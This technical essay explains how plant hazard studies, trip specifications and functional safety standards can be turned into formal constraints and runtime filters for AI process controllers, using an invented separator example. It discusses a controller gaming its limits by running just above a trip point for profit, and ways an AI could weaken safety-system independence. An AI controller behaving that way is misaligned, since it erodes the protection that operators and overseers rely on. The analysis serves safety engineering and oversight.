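# Deriving formal safety specifications for AI controllers from HAZOP studies and safe operating limits

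## The plant documents, the protection layers and the worked example

Process plants, such as refineries, chemical works and gas terminals, move liquids and gases through vessels, pumps and pipes, often hot and under pressure. The plant's ordinary control system, called the basic process control system, reads the sensors and moves the valves to keep each pressure, level and temperature near its target. Most of its control loops follow simple fixed rules. An AI controller would replace or direct some of these loops with a program trained on data, which can use many variables at once and may run the plant closer to its economic optimum. However, engineers cannot inspect the trained program to predict what it will do in conditions absent from its training data.

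One way to deal with this opacity is to surround the AI controller with constraints. A constraint is a statement about plant signals and time that a program can evaluate as satisfied or violated, for example that the level in a vessel never falls below 15%. Plant engineers have for decades recorded what can go wrong, how far each variable may stray and which device acts when it strays too far, and these records are a starting point for writing constraints. But they were written for people, who fill gaps from experience and know when a number does not apply. Translating the records into constraints loses some of their content and requires decisions about the rest.

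### What the documents contain and who writes them

*Safety Life Cycle per IEC / ISA 61511* (Goteti, 2020) is a Honeywell engineer's lecture on the process industry's standard for automatic trips. It describes the usual order of work. Engineers first produce a conceptual process design, then analyze its hazards. Next, they apply whatever protection they can find outside the trip system, such as relief valves. If too much risk remains, they define a trip, set a reliability target for it and write its specification. Detailed design, installation and testing follow.

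The table of safe operating limits comes early in this sequence. Process engineers usually compile it from equipment design data and revise it when later studies turn up something new. It lists the upper and lower values of process variables beyond which deviation has safety consequences, often with a short note on those consequences. Typical entries are the maximum pressure of a vessel and the lowest temperature its steel tolerates.

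In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a facilitator leads process engineers, instrument engineers and operators through the plant drawings in a long series of meetings, covering one section or "node" at a time. The team combines guide words such as "more" or "no" with process parameters, so "more" and "pressure" give the deviation "high pressure". It records each deviation's causes, consequences and safeguards in one row of a table. In Goteti's sample row, the node is a vessel that normally runs at 3 bar and may not exceed 5 bar. The deviation is high pressure, caused by a control valve stuck open, and it could lead to a rupture and major fire. The existing safeguard is a relief valve, and the team adds an alarm at 3.5 bar. An operator can easily understand this row, but a program can do very little with it because it contains no rate of pressure rise, no duration and no definition of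 "stuck open" in terms of a signal.

HAZOP teams judge likelihood coarsely, if at all. For the more serious scenarios, a smaller group therefore carries out a layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA), an order-of-magnitude estimate of how often a hazardous scenario gets past all its protection layers. The group compares this estimate with the frequency that the company tolerates. A protection layer is a safeguard that the group credits because it is independent of the initiating event and of the other credited safeguards. Each layer has a probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it does not act when an event (a demand) requires it to. Goteti's final estimate gives no credit to the alarm in his sample row because the alarm sits in the controller whose failure starts the scenario, although it stays on the plant and operators will respond to it.

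If the estimate exceeds the tolerable frequency, a safety instrumented function (SIF) must reduce it to that level. A SIF is a single automatic trip, such as closing a valve on low level. The safety instrumented system (SIS) carries out the plant's SIFs, and it has its own sensors, logic solver and valves so that a fault in the basic process control system does not disable it. The reduction needed determines the SIF's safety integrity level (SIL), which specifies how reliably it must work on a scale from 1 to 4. For trips with no more than one demand a year, SIL 1 corresponds to an average PFD between 0.1 and 0.01, SIL 2 to an average PFD between 0.01 and 0.001, and each higher level to a range ten times lower.

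Specialists in functional safety, usually instrument engineers by training, then write the safety requirements specification (SRS), which states what each SIF must do, how fast and how reliably. For the same vessel, Goteti specifies a shutdown valve that closes on loss of power or when a second pressure transmitter reads more than 3.75 bar. If the transmitter fails, a repair timer starts, and the valve closes when the timer runs out. The specification should also cover how operators reset the trip and how they bypass its input, but Goteti leaves these as open questions. The required speed depends on the process safety time, which is the time from a failure in the process or its control system to the hazardous event if no protection acts. That time has to cover the delay before the process reaches the trip point, the sensor's response, the computation and the valve's travel.

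The functional half of an SRS is already close to program logic, and an engineer could turn "close the valve above 3.75 bar" into a constraint in minutes. The reliability half sets a SIL, which depends on hardware, failure rates and the maintenance schedule, so observing a single correct trip can't establish it. In Goteti's worked case, the trip has a target of SIL 2, but with an ordinary valve and a yearly test its PFD is 0.0555, which is only SIL 1. Testing monthly or fitting a second valve brings it into the SIL 2 band without changing the logic.

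### From the control loop to the relief valve

The protection layers on Goteti's completed vessel act at successively higher pressures. The basic process control system holds the pressure at 3 bar. At 3.5 bar an alarm sounds and an operator is supposed to intervene. At 3.75 bar the SIS automatically closes the shutdown valve. At 4 bar a mechanical relief valve, which needs neither software nor power, opens and relieves the pressure. All of these layers act below the 5 bar limit. Gas detection, fire systems and emergency services act after a release, so they reduce the harm it does but not how often it happens.

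These layers differ considerably in reliability. Goteti lists typical PFDs of 0.1 for a control loop, 0.01 for a relief valve and 0.1 for an operator who responds to an alarm. For a person under stress, the PFD rises to between 0.5 and 1.0, where 1.0 means no protection.

An AI controller would work in the lowest layer, either moving valves itself or choosing targets for the loops that do. The upper layers exist to prevent the explosion, but their designers assumed that they would seldom have to act, so the controller's constraints should also keep it from triggering those layers often. The trip's reliability figure is based on the assumption of at most one demand a year. A controller that pushes the vessel to 3.75 bar every week and relies on the trip would invalidate that assumption, even though it would harm nobody on most days.

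### A separator with invented numbers

The following example is small enough to follow by hand. Its numbers are inventions, chosen for easy arithmetic, and they describe no real plant.

A high-pressure separator is a vessel in which gas and liquid separate, with the gas above the liquid. The liquid drains through a level valve into a low-pressure vessel. As long as liquid covers the outlet, it keeps gas out of the valve. If the level falls too far, high-pressure gas flows through the open valve into the low-pressure vessel, which is not strong enough to withstand it and can burst.

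One percent of level corresponds to 0.05 cubic metres of liquid. With the valve wide open and no inflow the level falls by 0.2% a second, which is an outflow of 0.01 cubic metres, or ten litres, a second. The basic process control system holds the level at a setpoint of 50%. Suppose that the valve sticks wide open at that moment and the inflow stops:

| Level | What happens at this level | Time since the failure | Liquid left above 5% |
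|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Setpoint | 0 s | 2.25 m³ |
| 30% | Low alarm sounds | 100 s | 1.25 m³ |
| 15% | Trip closes a separate shutdown valve | 175 s | 0.5 m³ |
| 5% | Gas breaks through | 225 s | none |

The times assume that no protection acts, so the process safety time for this failure is 225 seconds. An operator has 75 seconds between the alarm and the trip, which is little time to diagnose the fault and act. The SIS has 50 seconds between the trip and breakthrough for the transmitter to respond, the logic to run and the shutdown valve to close. A relief valve on the low-pressure vessel could form a last layer if it is large enough for the full flow of gas through the level valve.

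The HAZOP row for this vessel would list "low level" as the deviation, the stuck valve as the cause, the burst vessel as the consequence, and the alarm and the trip as safeguards. The LOPA would estimate how often the valve, the alarm and the trip fail together. The SRS would specify the 15% level, the shutdown valve and its closing time. The table of safe operating limits would give a lower limit for the level, which could be 15%, 5% or something in between, depending on site practice.

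### Statements about signals and time

The hazard depends on how the level changes over time, so an engineer needs a language that can express more than whether the level is above 15% now. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for statements about real-valued signals over time. Its simplest statements compare a signal with a number, such as L ≥ 30, where L is the level in percent. These can be joined with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", and two operators add time. "Always", written G for "globally", is true if the statement after it holds at every moment, and "eventually", written F for "finally", is true if the statement holds at at least one moment. Either operator can have a time bound. For example, F[0,60] evaluated at time t covers only the moments from t to t + 60 seconds.

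A single formula shows all of these together:

G ( L < 30 → F[0,60] L ≥ 30 )

In words, whenever the level is below 30%, it returns to 30% or higher within 60 seconds. The level can fall by at most 12 percentage points in that time, so a separator that satisfies the formula never drops below 18% and never reaches the trip. With a bound of 80 seconds, the formula would permit a fall to 14%, which is past the trip point. The time bound therefore has to come from the physics of the vessel, and the HAZOP row doesn't include it.

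A program can evaluate the formula on a recorded signal without human judgement. It can also calculate a margin. For the simpler statement "always L ≥ 15", a record whose lowest value is 18% satisfies the constraint by three percentage points, which is often more useful to an operator than "satisfied" alone. Evaluation on a running plant is harder. Forty seconds into a dip below 30%, the formula is neither satisfied nor violated, since the level may still recover in time. The program has to predict whether it will, because if it waits for the result, it will detect a violation too late to prevent it.

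### The guaranteed-safe AI framework

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue in the position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a safety-critical AI system, because testers may miss failures. They instead propose a quantitative guarantee that rests on three parts.

The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world. It should cover uncertainty whether or not engineers can express it as probabilities. A very simple model is enough for the separator. The level changes at a rate of inflow minus outflow, divided by 0.05 cubic metres per percent, and the outflow lies between zero and ten litres a second. Nobody knows what the equipment upstream will deliver, so the model allows any inflow from zero upwards. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend the same approach for human behaviour and other things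 too complex to model closely, with a set of possible behaviours in the model and a proof that holds for every one of them.

The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable, and the formula above is a small example. A world model lets engineers write the specification about outcomes, such as the level itself, and verify it. Without one, the authors point out, engineers can verify only relations between the AI system's inputs and outputs, for instance that it never commands the valve beyond 80%.

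The verifier supplies an auditable proof that the AI system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. In the example, the proof takes only a few lines of arithmetic. If the controller shuts the level valve within 60 seconds after the level falls past 30%, the level stays at or above 18% whatever the inflow does. This calculation neglects the valve's travel time. A trained neural network that controls dozens of valves needs far more complex proof methods, and the authors concede that such proofs are difficult even for fairly simple programs.

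The guarantee holds only "relative to the world model". Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a property proven over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With one step per second and a one-in-a-million chance of error at each step, this bound falls to about 92% after a day. The bound is pessimistic, since most modelling errors do no harm, but it indicates how much the guarantee depends on the plant matching its model.

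A second weakness is that the specification itself may be wrong. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities by AI scientists from several countries, separates verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"). The verifier deals only with verification, so it cannot show that 30% and 60 seconds express what the HAZOP team was worried about. Dalrymple and colleagues add that a measure which tracks safety well in normal use can stop tracking it once a system optimises against that measure. Plant limits seem vulnerable to this. An operator who reads "trip at 15%" keeps well away from 15%, but a controller with a reward for throughput and the constraint "stay above 15%" may run at 15.1% all year.

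### Plants as an early domain

Process plants look like a natural first place to try the framework. The physics is mostly known, the industry is wary of untested software, and hand-written rules for a few well-understood hazards are much easier to formalise than a general notion of harm. Dalrymple and colleagues also require a trustworthy backup system that can bring the process to a safe state when the AI controller has to be disabled, and many plants already have an SIS that could fill this role. The plants' hazard records also contain a first draft of the specification.

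The founding documents give plants less support than this argument suggests. None of the eight worked examples in the position paper is a process plant; they range from code translation and self-driving cars to the climate. The main funder has been the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public agency that backed a programme on the idea with £59 million. The programme's founding thesis, Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), named electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks as possible early demonstrations. Chemical plants first appear in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals from August of that year, where "industrial (e.g. chemical) process operations" is one entry in a long list. The call's criteria for an early domain included settled science, predictable behaviour, a strong need for trust, existing controllers to compare against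 and a potential value of billions of pounds, but not written hazard records. The closest thing to an argument based on documents is a remark that teams in the first phase would draft specifications by hand or identify existing ones.

The programme has since moved away from plants. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved so quickly that ARIA no longer saw much value in a dedicated machine-learning team. ARIA dropped that part of the programme and widened the mathematical toolkit beyond the control of physical systems. His leading candidate for a demonstration was now a formally verified firewall, partly because feedback comes faster in information technology. In the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), the programme's new director, Ammann, puts cybersecurity first and names industrial processes among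 the fields to enter as the tools mature. She also thinks the original political aim, timely international agreement on AI behind verified "gatekeepers", is less likely to be achieved than before.

This is a change of priority, and neither Dalrymple nor Ammann gives a technical reason against plants. Ammann still describes a main controller, a runtime monitor and a certified backup as one possible application, and a process engineer would recognise this arrangement. But the programme is due to end in late 2027, which leaves little time for slow-moving industries. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, the current funding round closes on 31 October 2026 and will support only a small number of projects. Some industrial work continues. The software company HASH reports in its own *Safeguarded AI* that it is applying the programme's methods to chemical and biopharmaceutical supply chains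 and manufacturing, with firms in the industry.

Anyone working on process plants will start with the plant's existing documents: a HAZOP row, a frequency estimate, a trip specification and a table of limits for every vessel like the separator. They then have to work out which of these can become constraints, and what is lost in the conversion.

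## Choosing what the AI controller may move

Engineers have to decide which signals the AI controller may write before they translate any hazard record into constraints. A controller that suggests a level setpoint for the separator needs different constraints from one that moves the level valve. In *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process*, Koelemij (2026), a consultant with a long career in process automation, distinguishes an AI system's capability (what it can do) from its authority (what it may influence in the plant). Koelemij argues that authority matters more for risk because it shortens the path from a digital decision to a physical consequence.

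### Five rungs of authority

At the lowest level, the AI controller only gives advice. It displays a proposed setpoint, and an operator decides whether to enter it. All conventional control stays in place, and an error reaches the process only when a person acts on it, usually minutes later. The constraints apply to the proposals, which should lie within the limits for the current operating mode and be based on recent data. However, operators may stop checking advice that is nearly always right, and Koelemij points out that advice can also change how they interpret alarms.

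The chemical company Evonik Oxeno uses advice of this kind at its sites in Marl and Antwerp. According to Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations*, the company's researchers found that daily steam use in one distillation process fell by an average of 6% after operators received a dashboard with the model's recommendations in late 2024. Other changes in the plant may have contributed. Evonik is also working on sending the results to the control system automatically, which would give the models more authority.

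At the next level, the AI controller proposes setpoint changes within fixed bounds, and each change takes effect once an operator approves it. The constraints must limit each setpoint's range and rate of change. The control loops still move the valves, and the alarms and trips work as before. An error in an approved change affects the process as fast as the control loop responds.

If the controller writes setpoints without approval, the constraints also have to cover conditions the operator would have noticed, such as a faulty sensor, a bypassed alarm or a plant that is still starting up. RLCore's vendor page *Safety Guardrails* lists typical measures: a range for each setpoint, a limit on the change per step, limits on process variables, alarms to operators and an off button. Separate ranges can miss bad combinations, such as a high feed rate and a low coolant flow, which may each be acceptable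 but together could overheat a reactor. The control loops still correct ordinary disturbances, but they will also follow a wrong setpoint, and its effect can begin within seconds.

An AI controller that moves valves directly replaces the conventional control loop. Its errors reach the valve in the next control cycle, often within a second. Alarms, trips and relief valves remain, but no conventional loop corrects the controller's mistakes unless engineers keep one on standby. The constraints must therefore relate valve movement to the process variable, including how fast the valve travels and how the process responds.

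The top rung is a role inside the SIS, such as deciding when to trip. The constraints would have to guarantee a trip in every hazardous condition, including those absent from the training data. If the AI missed one, only mechanical protection such as a relief valve would remain. The error could also stay hidden for years, until the first real demand. Koelemij wants independent safety functions kept outside the authority of AI systems. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies on AI in systems that control physical equipment. It advises that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". A program that reads the SIS's test records and flags a slow valve is much less of a concern, provided it cannot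 write anything back.

### Setpoint or valve in the separator

Suppose the AI controller may choose the separator's level setpoint between 40% and 60% and change it by at most one percentage point a minute. The ordinary level loop still moves the valve. With S for the setpoint in percent, the range is a very simple constraint:

G ( 40 ≤ S ≤ 60 )

The rate limit compares each new setpoint with the value a minute earlier. Both constraints concern only the controller's own output, so a program can check them before it passes the setpoint on, without predicting the level.

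In the worst case, the controller lowers the setpoint from 50% to 40% as fast as it can, which takes ten minutes. During that time, the loop only has to drain 0.05 cubic metres a minute more than flows in, and this extra flow is about 8% of what the valve can pass when fully open. The level settles near 40%, ten points above the low alarm.

The lower level still reduces the safety margin somewhat. If the valve sticks wide open and the inflow stops while the level is at 40%, the alarm sounds after 50 seconds instead of 100, and gas breaks through after 175 seconds instead of 225. Allowing operation at 40% therefore shortens the process safety time by 50 seconds, and the SRS should use the shorter time. After the alarm sounds or the level reaches the trip point, the operator and the SIS have as much time to respond as before.

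With direct control of the valve, the controller can open it fully while nothing flows in. The level then falls exactly as it does with a stuck valve.

| Effect of an AI error, starting at 50% | Setpoint between 40% and 60% | Direct control of the valve |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest fall in level | 1 point a minute | 12 points a minute |
| Time to the low alarm at 30% | Level stays near 40% or above | 100 s |
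| Time to the trip at 15% | Level stays near 40% or above | 175 s |
| First safeguard to respond | Level loop | Operator, after the alarm |

The setpoint column assumes that the level loop works and the inflow is enough to hold the level. Limiting the valve to a fixed range would not give the same protection. If the flow is proportional to the valve opening, capping the opening at 50% limits the outflow to five litres a second. The level then rises whenever the inflow exceeds that, but with no inflow it can still fall from 50% to the trip point in 350 seconds. A useful constraint therefore has to depend on the level, and a runtime filter has to predict the level before allowing a valve command.

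Engineers could also keep the conventional level loop on standby and let it take over when the level leaves the band from 40% to 60%. If the valve needs ten seconds to close, the level falls by at most two more points, to 38%. This recovers most of the protection of setpoint control. But the standby loop uses the same valve and usually the same level transmitter, so it doesn't help if a shared part has failed.

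### What industry has deployed

Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, has published a fairly detailed account of an AI directly controlling valves on a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column produces butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. It belonged to JSR when the trial began and now belongs to ENEOS Materials. The performance figures are claims by Yokogawa and its customer.

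Conventional control had failed to keep the liquid level steady while making full use of waste heat, partly because rain and snow disturbed the column, so operators set two valves by hand. Engineers built a simulator from the plant's design data and used it to train a controller by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward (Yokogawa, 2022). They then compared the controller's behaviour with past and live plant data and asked veteran operators whether they were satisfied with its commands. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the AI at first only recommended valve positions, which operators entered themselves. The controller later moved the valves itself for 35 consecutive days in January and February 2022. The existing interlocks stayed in place, and the team prepared responses to an AI malfunction. The project took a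 year and a half.

The trial continued after a maintenance shutdown, and ENEOS Materials agreed to adopt the controller formally in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) claims that the controller used 40% less steam than manual control and ran for almost a year without problems. The steam figure does not show how the AI would compare with a well-functioning automatic loop, because the column had none. Yokogawa also states that the same AI model remained usable after the plant was modified during the shutdown, but its later account describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022. Both may be true, but a year of operation with a revised model is weaker evidence that the original was robust.

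In Yokogawa's later account, plant staff report that the controller works within 5% of the target level. During the first 35 days, several operators called to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they had not thought of. They have since become comfortable with it, and the staff put its reliability at "100%". A year of operation can't support that figure, because if failures occur at a constant average rate, a year without any is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate of about three failures a year.

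A larger deployment followed at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Yokogawa (2025) reports that several coordinated AI agents directly control the unit that removes acid gases. The company trained them on a simulator, introduced them in three phases and kept the plant's existing safety functions. Yokogawa reports initial savings of 10% to 15% in steam and in amine, the liquid that absorbs the gases, and about 5% in power. A detailed evaluation was still under way when it announced these figures.

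Honeywell, another control-system vendor, is testing a different role for AI at Borouge's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, United Arab Emirates, in a trial the companies announced in June 2025. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026), Honeywell describes the trial as a live proof of concept in which AI agents act on the operator's behalf to resolve abnormal situations. Indian Chemical News' *Honeywell pushes industrial automation toward autonomous control rooms* reports the company's claim that early pilots could predict abnormal events five to ten minutes before the alarms. This may be possible for faults that develop slowly. In the separator, the alarm sounds 100 seconds after the valve sticks, so a five-minute warning would have to come before the valve sticks.

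Two recent refinery projects do not give AI closed-loop control. Chemical Processing's *Honeywell Launches AI Platform at Dangote Refinery* reports that Honeywell plans a system to help engineers at the Nigerian refinery find bottlenecks and evaluate adjustments. Honeywell's preliminary estimate of the benefit is more than $60 million a year. Oil & Gas Journal's *Digitalization paying off for Rompetrol's Petromidia refinery* describes real-time adjustments at a Romanian refinery, but these come from advanced process control. This established technique uses a mathematical model to predict the process and sends setpoints to the control loops. Plants with such software already let a program write setpoints without approval for each change. An AI controller could use the same connection and many of the same bounds.

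### For and against direct control of valves

The Yokkaichi column is the best argument for direct control. No conventional loop there could follow its setpoints well enough, so better setpoints would not have helped. The AI could also move two valves at the same time, which the operators could not.

Direct control can also respond better to fast disturbances. Suppose liquid normally enters and leaves the separator at five litres a second, and a surge from upstream raises the inflow to 15 litres a second for one minute. The valve passes only ten litres a second when fully open, so the level rises six points, from 50% to 56%. If an upstream sensor gives a minute's warning, a controller that moves the valve can open it fully before the surge arrives. The level then falls to 44% and is back at 50% when the surge has passed. A controller that may change the setpoint by only one point a minute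 lowers the level to 49% before the surge, which then raises it to 55%.

In this vessel 55% does no harm, and engineers could get the same benefit by connecting the upstream sensor to a conventional loop. Constraints are difficult to write here because, for the first minute, the useful action looks exactly like the dangerous one, with the valve wide open and the level falling. A constraint that stops the error this early also prevents the benefit, so the constraint must allow some fall in level and rely on a later intervention.

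CISA recommends limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop, partly because problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. It also calls for a fallback to conventional automation or manual operation. In practice, this advice favours letting the AI move setpoints rather than valves, because an operator can review a setpoint that moves one point a minute but cannot approve a valve command every second.

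The fallback is also less reliable where the case for direct control is strongest. The staff at Yokkaichi say they can simply stop the AI and return to normal operation. For these two valves, normal operation used to mean that an operator adjusted them by hand, and operators will probably get worse at this if they no longer do it every day. Direct control of the valves seems defensible if the process is slow enough for a handover and the operators keep practising. The separator already has a working level loop, so it is better to let the AI move the loop's setpoint.

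### Keeping the safety system separate

A trip is useful only if it still works when the control system has failed. E2G's *Engineering 101*, an introduction from an engineering consultancy, explains that shared sensors, logic solvers or valves allow one fault to disable both the control system and the trip. If the separator's control transmitter sticks at 50%, the level loop may drain the vessel, but a trip with its own transmitter still acts at 15%. A separate logic solver keeps running if the control system crashes, and a separate shutdown valve can close when the level valve is stuck. E2G adds that the wiring should be physically separate.

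Networks and engineering tools need the same restrictions. The SIS can send measurements to the AI controller but should not accept commands from it. For operational systems in general, CISA prefers designs that push data outwards and give the AI no persistent inbound access. Koelemij argues that AI and optimisation systems should have no permission to change trip settings, alter shutdown logic or bypass safeguards. The AI must therefore also have no access to the workstation and accounts that engineers use to program the SIS.

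An AI controller can weaken this arrangement even if nobody changes the SIS hardware. A project team that wants better data may connect the controller to the trip's level transmitter instead of a separate one. If that transmitter sticks at 50%, the controller may drain the vessel while the trip still receives a normal reading. The fault that creates the demand also disables the trip, so the team can no longer treat the trip as independent of the controller in the LOPA.

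More frequent demands on the trip are harder to notice. A disturbance that lowers the level by 26 points sets off only the alarm when the setpoint is 50%, because the level falls to 24%, but it activates the trip when the setpoint is 40%. A controller that runs near 40% because doing so is more profitable could therefore cause more than the one demand a year that the trip's reliability figure allows for.

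Loss of practice weakens the operator's response to alarms, which the LOPA may credit as a protection layer. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. Honeywell advertises, in Hydrocarbon Processing, that its agents let less experienced operators run a plant with knowledge comparable to a veteran's. When the agents fail, these operators lose that help just when they need a veteran's knowledge. The typical PFD of 0.1 for an alarm response would then be too optimistic.

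Write access to the trip settings is the most direct threat. If an AI program lowers the separator's trip point from 15% to 10%, the SIS has 25 seconds instead of 50 before gas breaks through, and the shutdown valve may be too slow. The program could be the AI controller, but it could also be an AI assistant that helps engineers with configuration and gains access through an ordinary engineering account. CISA recommends that logs identify AI systems separately from human users and other machines, which would at least show whether an AI system made the change.

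E2G warns that a new setpoint, feedstock or throughput can also invalidate the assumptions behind a trip, even when the trip itself is unchanged, and that plants often fail to review such changes. An AI controller may change setpoints every few minutes, too often for a formal review of each change. The management-of-change review must therefore cover the whole range from 40% to 60% before the controller goes into service, including the shorter process safety time at 40%.

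## What the functional safety standards say about AI controllers

Functional safety is the part of plant safety that depends on protective systems working correctly when needed. Two families of standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) cover it for process plants. IEC 61508 applies to electronic safety systems in any industry and is the basis for standards in particular industries. IEC 61511, which Goteti's lecture follows, is the process industry's version. Roughly speaking, a company that makes transmitters or logic solvers for trips works to IEC 61508, and the engineers who combine these devices into a plant's SIS work to IEC 61511.

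Neither family of standards was written with trained controllers in mind. But IEC 61511 limits how much trust engineers may place in the basic process control system, and the same limits apply whether the controller is a simple loop or a neural network.

### Limits on the ordinary control system

Part 1 of IEC 61511, as practitioners usually cite it, requires engineers to assume at least 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour when they estimate how often failures of the basic process control system place a demand on a protection layer, unless the control system itself conforms to the standard. This is about 0.09 failures a year, or one every 11 years.

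Part 1 also limits the risk reduction that a LOPA may claim for a protective function within the control system, such as an override that closes a valve on low level. The limit is a factor of ten, which corresponds to the PFD of 0.1 that Goteti lists for a control loop.

Both limits lie at the edge of SIL 1. A PFD of 0.1 is the upper end of the SIL 1 band for trips with rare demands. For functions with more than one demand a year, IEC 61508 uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour instead, and the SIL 1 band begins just below 10⁻⁵. Engineers therefore can't claim SIL 1 performance for an ordinary control system unless they build and manage it like a safety system.

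Engineers can't assume that a new controller achieves a dangerous failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour just because the floor allows that figure. The figure is plausible for conventional loops because engineers have decades of experience with them. To demonstrate it for an AI controller from operating experience alone, at 95% confidence, they would need about 300,000 hours (34 years) without a dangerous failure. The year of operation at Yokkaichi supports only a rate 34 times higher. Several identical controllers could accumulate the hours faster, but only if they run the same model on similar processes.

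How much this number matters in the separator depends on what the AI controls. If the AI moves the level valve directly, its dangerous failures drain the vessel, and the LOPA needs a rate for them. If it only chooses a setpoint between 40% and 60%, the level loop still holds the level, and the loop's failure rate remains the main input to the LOPA.

IEC 61511 also requires engineers to keep the SIS separate enough from a control system that doesn't conform to the standard that the control system can't compromise the SIS's integrity. The two may exchange information. They may also share a device, but if its failure would both create a demand on the SIS and disable the trip, engineers have to show by analysis that the overall risk is acceptable. The rule therefore doesn't strictly forbid connecting the AI controller to the trip's level transmitter, but the analysis would have to include a stuck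 transmitter.

These rules are not about to change. IEC's *Functional safety* (2026), the complete set of IEC 61511 sold since February 2026, still contains the 2016 text of part 1, which is about five years older than the Yokkaichi trial, with its 2017 amendment.

### Usage levels and technology classes

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, addresses AI more directly. It offers guidance but sets no binding requirements. It covers AI inside a safety function, AI used to develop safety functions, and conventional safety functions that protect AI-controlled equipment. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

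The report explains why trained models fit poorly into the existing standards. Software doesn't wear out, so its faults come from mistakes in specification, design or coding. The standards prevent these mistakes by prescribing careful work at every stage, starting with a written specification. Developers of trained models rely less on a specification and more on data. If the data omit an important case, the model may handle it wrongly, even if the developers wrote the code carefully.

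TR 5469 therefore sorts AI applications by what the AI does (the usage level) and by how well engineers can assure the technology. The examples in the following table apply the usage levels to a process plant, and those for levels A2 and C follow examples in TR 5469.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside the safety system and can make automatic decisions | A neural network decides when to trip |
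| A2 | Works inside the safety system without making automatic decisions | A diagnostic program in the SIS flags a slow valve |
| B1 | Helps to develop a safety function that can make automatic decisions | A language model drafts trip logic |
| B2 | Helps to develop a safety function that makes no automatic decisions | A language model drafts a diagnostic display |
| C | Is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A controller changes how often the trip has to act |
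| D | Is outside the safety function and, because of segregation and behaviour control, has no effect on it | A program reads old plant data and writes nothing back |

The technology class describes how far engineers can assure the AI. They can develop and review class I technology under the existing standards. For class II, those standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods, such as further testing, that achieve the necessary risk reduction. For class III, they know of no adequate set of methods. A single program can contain components of different classes. In TR 5469's example, a neural network's software libraries are class I, while the trained model that uses them is more likely class II or III.

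At levels A to C, class I technology can follow the existing standards, class II needs additional requirements, and the report offers no solution for class III. At level D, the existing standards are enough for all three classes. The report assumes that AI at levels A to C has finished learning before it enters service, because a model that keeps learning moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested. AI may learn during operation only at level D.

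### Classifying the separator's controller

The separator's AI controller chooses a level setpoint and has no role in the trip, so level A does not apply. Level B does not apply either, as long as nobody used the AI to design the SIS.

The controller is at level C rather than D if it can affect the trip. With a range from 40% to 60% it can, because a 26-point drop in level reaches the trip from 40% but not from 50%. An AI that moves the valve directly is also at level C, but its effect is far stronger because it can drain the vessel by itself.

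Engineers could try to reach level D by narrowing the range to between 50% and 60%, assuming that a high level creates no hazard of its own. The same drop then leaves the level at 24% or higher. This removes the most obvious effect on the trip, but changing the setpoint all day also wears the level valve faster. A worn valve may stick more often, and a stuck valve is the failure that the trip protects against. The constraints would therefore also have to limit how often the controller changes the setpoint.

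TR 5469 gives sandboxes and hypervisors, which isolate programs that share a computer, as examples of segregation. They can stop the AI from corrupting other software, but the separator's controller still affects the trip via the liquid in the vessel, so Level D here depends mostly on behaviour control, meaning the constraints.

The class depends on how the controller works. Suppose it is a small neural network with three inputs (level, inflow and valve position), frozen before it enters service. Engineers could test its output on a fine grid across all three ranges and look for setpoints that are too low or change too fast. Class II seems plausible with additional methods like this. A large language model that reads alarm messages and writes setpoints would more likely be class III, because nobody can test it on all the messages it might receive. Under the report's scheme, such a model would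 be acceptable only at level D, where conventional constraints prevent it from affecting the trip.

TR 5469 includes this arrangement among its architectures, as a supervision function that uses constraints to keep a system within safe limits. A runtime filter that checks every setpoint before it reaches the level loop would be an example. Another architecture detects a problem and switches away from the AI, for example to a conventional level loop on standby.

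However, if the argument for level D depends on the filter, engineers have to decide how reliable the filter must be. It gets no credit in the LOPA if it runs on the same hardware as the AI controller and a fault in that hardware starts the scenario. If it ran on separate hardware with independent sensors, engineers could claim a risk reduction of up to ten for it as part of the basic process control system. To claim more, they would have to build it as a SIF to IEC 61511. If they wrote it in a general-purpose programming language rather than one of the restricted languages common for trip logic, the software requirements of IEC 61508 would also apply.

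### The third edition of IEC 61508

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), the draft third edition of part 1, adds the three classes to the standard as "software technology classes". Its scope covers class I algorithms, and also class II algorithms in combination with the additional requirements of ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification developed from TR 5469.

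The scope does not list class III, and a note mentions it only in connection with hardware. Under that note, engineers can apply SILs to the computer that runs an algorithm of any class. A company could run a class III neural network on SIL 2 hardware, but the SIL would not cover the network's decisions. Under the draft, the company would have no recognised way to show that a safety function with class III software conforms to the standard.

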